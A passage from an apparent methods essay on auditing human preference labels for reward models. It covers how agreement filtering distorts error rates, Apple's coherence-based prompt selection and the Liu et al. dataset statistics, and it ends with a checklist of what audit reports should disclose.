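Filtering removes more than half of the safety pairs. If their errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard, the error rate among the remaining pairs falls from 24% to about 3%. In practice, the remaining pairs would mostly be easy requests, and the reward model would get little training on the borderline requests the category is meant to cover. In code, where annotators make the same mistakes, the error rate falls only to about 19%, and code now makes up a larger share of the data.

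After this filter, agreement is 100% in every category, which hides the problem. The filtered kappas of HelpSteer3-Preference may hide it too. *PORT* adds that filtering can discard a whole pair when only some of its tokens are faulty.

Apple (2025) applies a related idea to prompts in its technical report on the Apple Intelligence models. Its human graders differed on about 20–30% of a random sample of preference data, usually where the prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. Apple then trained a separate reward model to predict how coherent the labels for a prompt would be, for example whether people would choose the response with the higher predicted helpfulness. For reinforcement learning, it selected the prompts with the highest predicted coherence among prompts of similar content.

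Apple reports gains of 4% on Arena Hard and 7% on AlpacaEval, and a rise of 1.3–2.0% in overall satisfaction among human graders. These gains are relative to its previous text-only dataset, so other differences between the two datasets could account for some of them.

The approach is well justified because it avoids optimizing a language model on prompts where the reward model's scores are least trustworthy. Choosing prompts within neighbourhoods may also protect rare topics better than using one cut-off for the whole dataset. But the language model is then trained on fewer subjective and difficult prompts, which users will still send. A developer who selects prompts this way should test the model separately on the ones left out.

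Liu and colleagues filtered out 14 million of their 40 million pairs. They say that not all of the discarded pairs were incorrect or useless, and they leave the question of which examples the pipeline removes, and why, to future work. The collection was already uneven, with information seeking and coding making up 73% of the prompts and brainstorming 0.16%. Over 95% of the pairs were in English. A filter that was slightly too strict on brainstorming could remove most of that category without noticeably changing the overall figures.

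### What an audit report should disclose

Someone reading an audit needs enough detail to tell a reliable category from one that a filter has cleaned up. For each category, the report should give:

- the definition, how pairs were assigned to it, and how often a second person assigns them the same way
- the number of pairs collected, labelled and left after each filter
- agreement before any filtering, with the statistic and the number of labels per pair
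- repeat consistency, the number of repeats and the time between the two labels
- who made the reference labels, which tools they used, whether they could see the original labels, and how many pairs they couldn't settle
- the reward model's accuracy on recorded and reference labels, with confidence intervals
- how many labels the developer changed, flipped or dropped, and the results on new pairs afterwards

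The report should also list every category the auditor tested, including those with no problems, and mark which ones the auditor suspected beforehand. Otherwise readers can't judge how many categories look weak only by chance.

Annotators' working conditions also matter, and Liu and colleagues set a good example by describing theirs. They used fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, who spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. But they say only that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. Their stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000. Exact counts by category would show how much of the dataset people had checked.
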